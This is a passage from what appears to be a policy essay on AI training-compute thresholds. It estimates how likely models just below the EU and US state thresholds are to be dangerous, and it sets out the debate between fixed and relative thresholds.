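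Hacking also provides direct evidence that skills within one field can improve at different rates. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether the model had become much better at finding flaws in practice. A test of only one of these skills could have been misleading about the other.

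Seven months is a large lead compared with the early buffers. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it would grow by a factor of about 3.6 in seven months. A full sixfold buffer would cover that increase. But after a fourfold step between tests, only a factor of 1.5 would remain, which is too little.

However, the observational scaling study found that most abilities rise together. A model far behind the frontier in general ability is therefore unlikely to lead in a demanding skill, unless its developer specialised in that skill. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for specialised models by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but only 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

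### Whether the legal thresholds leave enough room

We can apply the same calculation to the legal thresholds if we assume that an average model becomes dangerous at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. The EU threshold is 40 times lower, so with the 41-fold spread, a model just below it would have about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous. The California and New York threshold is only four times lower, and a model just below it would have about a 17% chance.

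These margins shrink every year because the thresholds stay fixed while methods improve. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, the average dangerous level in the example falls to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU margin is then fourfold, and the chance that a model just below the threshold is dangerous rises from 0.5% to 17%. If efficiency improves only threefold, the margin is 13-fold and the chance is about 4%.

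Some capable models are already near or below the thresholds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost the same as GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI estimates that it falls just under the EU threshold, although the estimate is too uncertain to say which side the model is on. Judging by the compute figure from Anthropic's chief architect, most Claude models released in 2026 would fall below the higher American threshold, though one larger model would bring the company under the law.

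### The dispute over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the most suitable single measure for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. It tends to rise with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. But they call it an imperfect proxy for risk and don't think it should determine on its own which safeguards a model needs. They think crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, whose results can then guide the safeguards.

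In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds short-sighted and likely to fail. The relation between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing, and smaller models often beat much larger ones. Better data, distillation, tuning and extra compute when the model is used can all improve it without adding much to its training compute. Hooker recommends that governments that still use thresholds adjust them as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

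Both sides accept that compute predicts risk imperfectly, but they disagree about whether it is still worth using. That depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. With the 41-fold spread and a 29-fold margin, about 99 of every 100 models right at the threshold would be harmless. Testing each of them for a few weeks may be reasonable if it finds the hundredth, but banning them all would be very hard to justify.

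Hooker's objection is stronger for models below the threshold. A filter can find dangerous models only among those it selects, and a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year. The gains since 2024 from reasoning training and from training on stronger models' answers have mostly strengthened the objection.

Raising a fixed threshold would select fewer harmless models but miss more of the efficient ones. Leaving it in place would catch more of those efficient models but also select more harmless ones. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that more than a hundred models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They found that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would select a much steadier number each year.

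A relative threshold fits the finding that new abilities usually appear first in the largest runs, and it would keep the testing load manageable. But with the 41-fold spread, a model trained with a tenth of the largest run's compute has about a 6% chance of matching or beating an average model trained with the full amount. Models just below the threshold also become more capable as the largest runs grow and methods improve, so they could eventually be dangerous even if they were still well behind the leaders.
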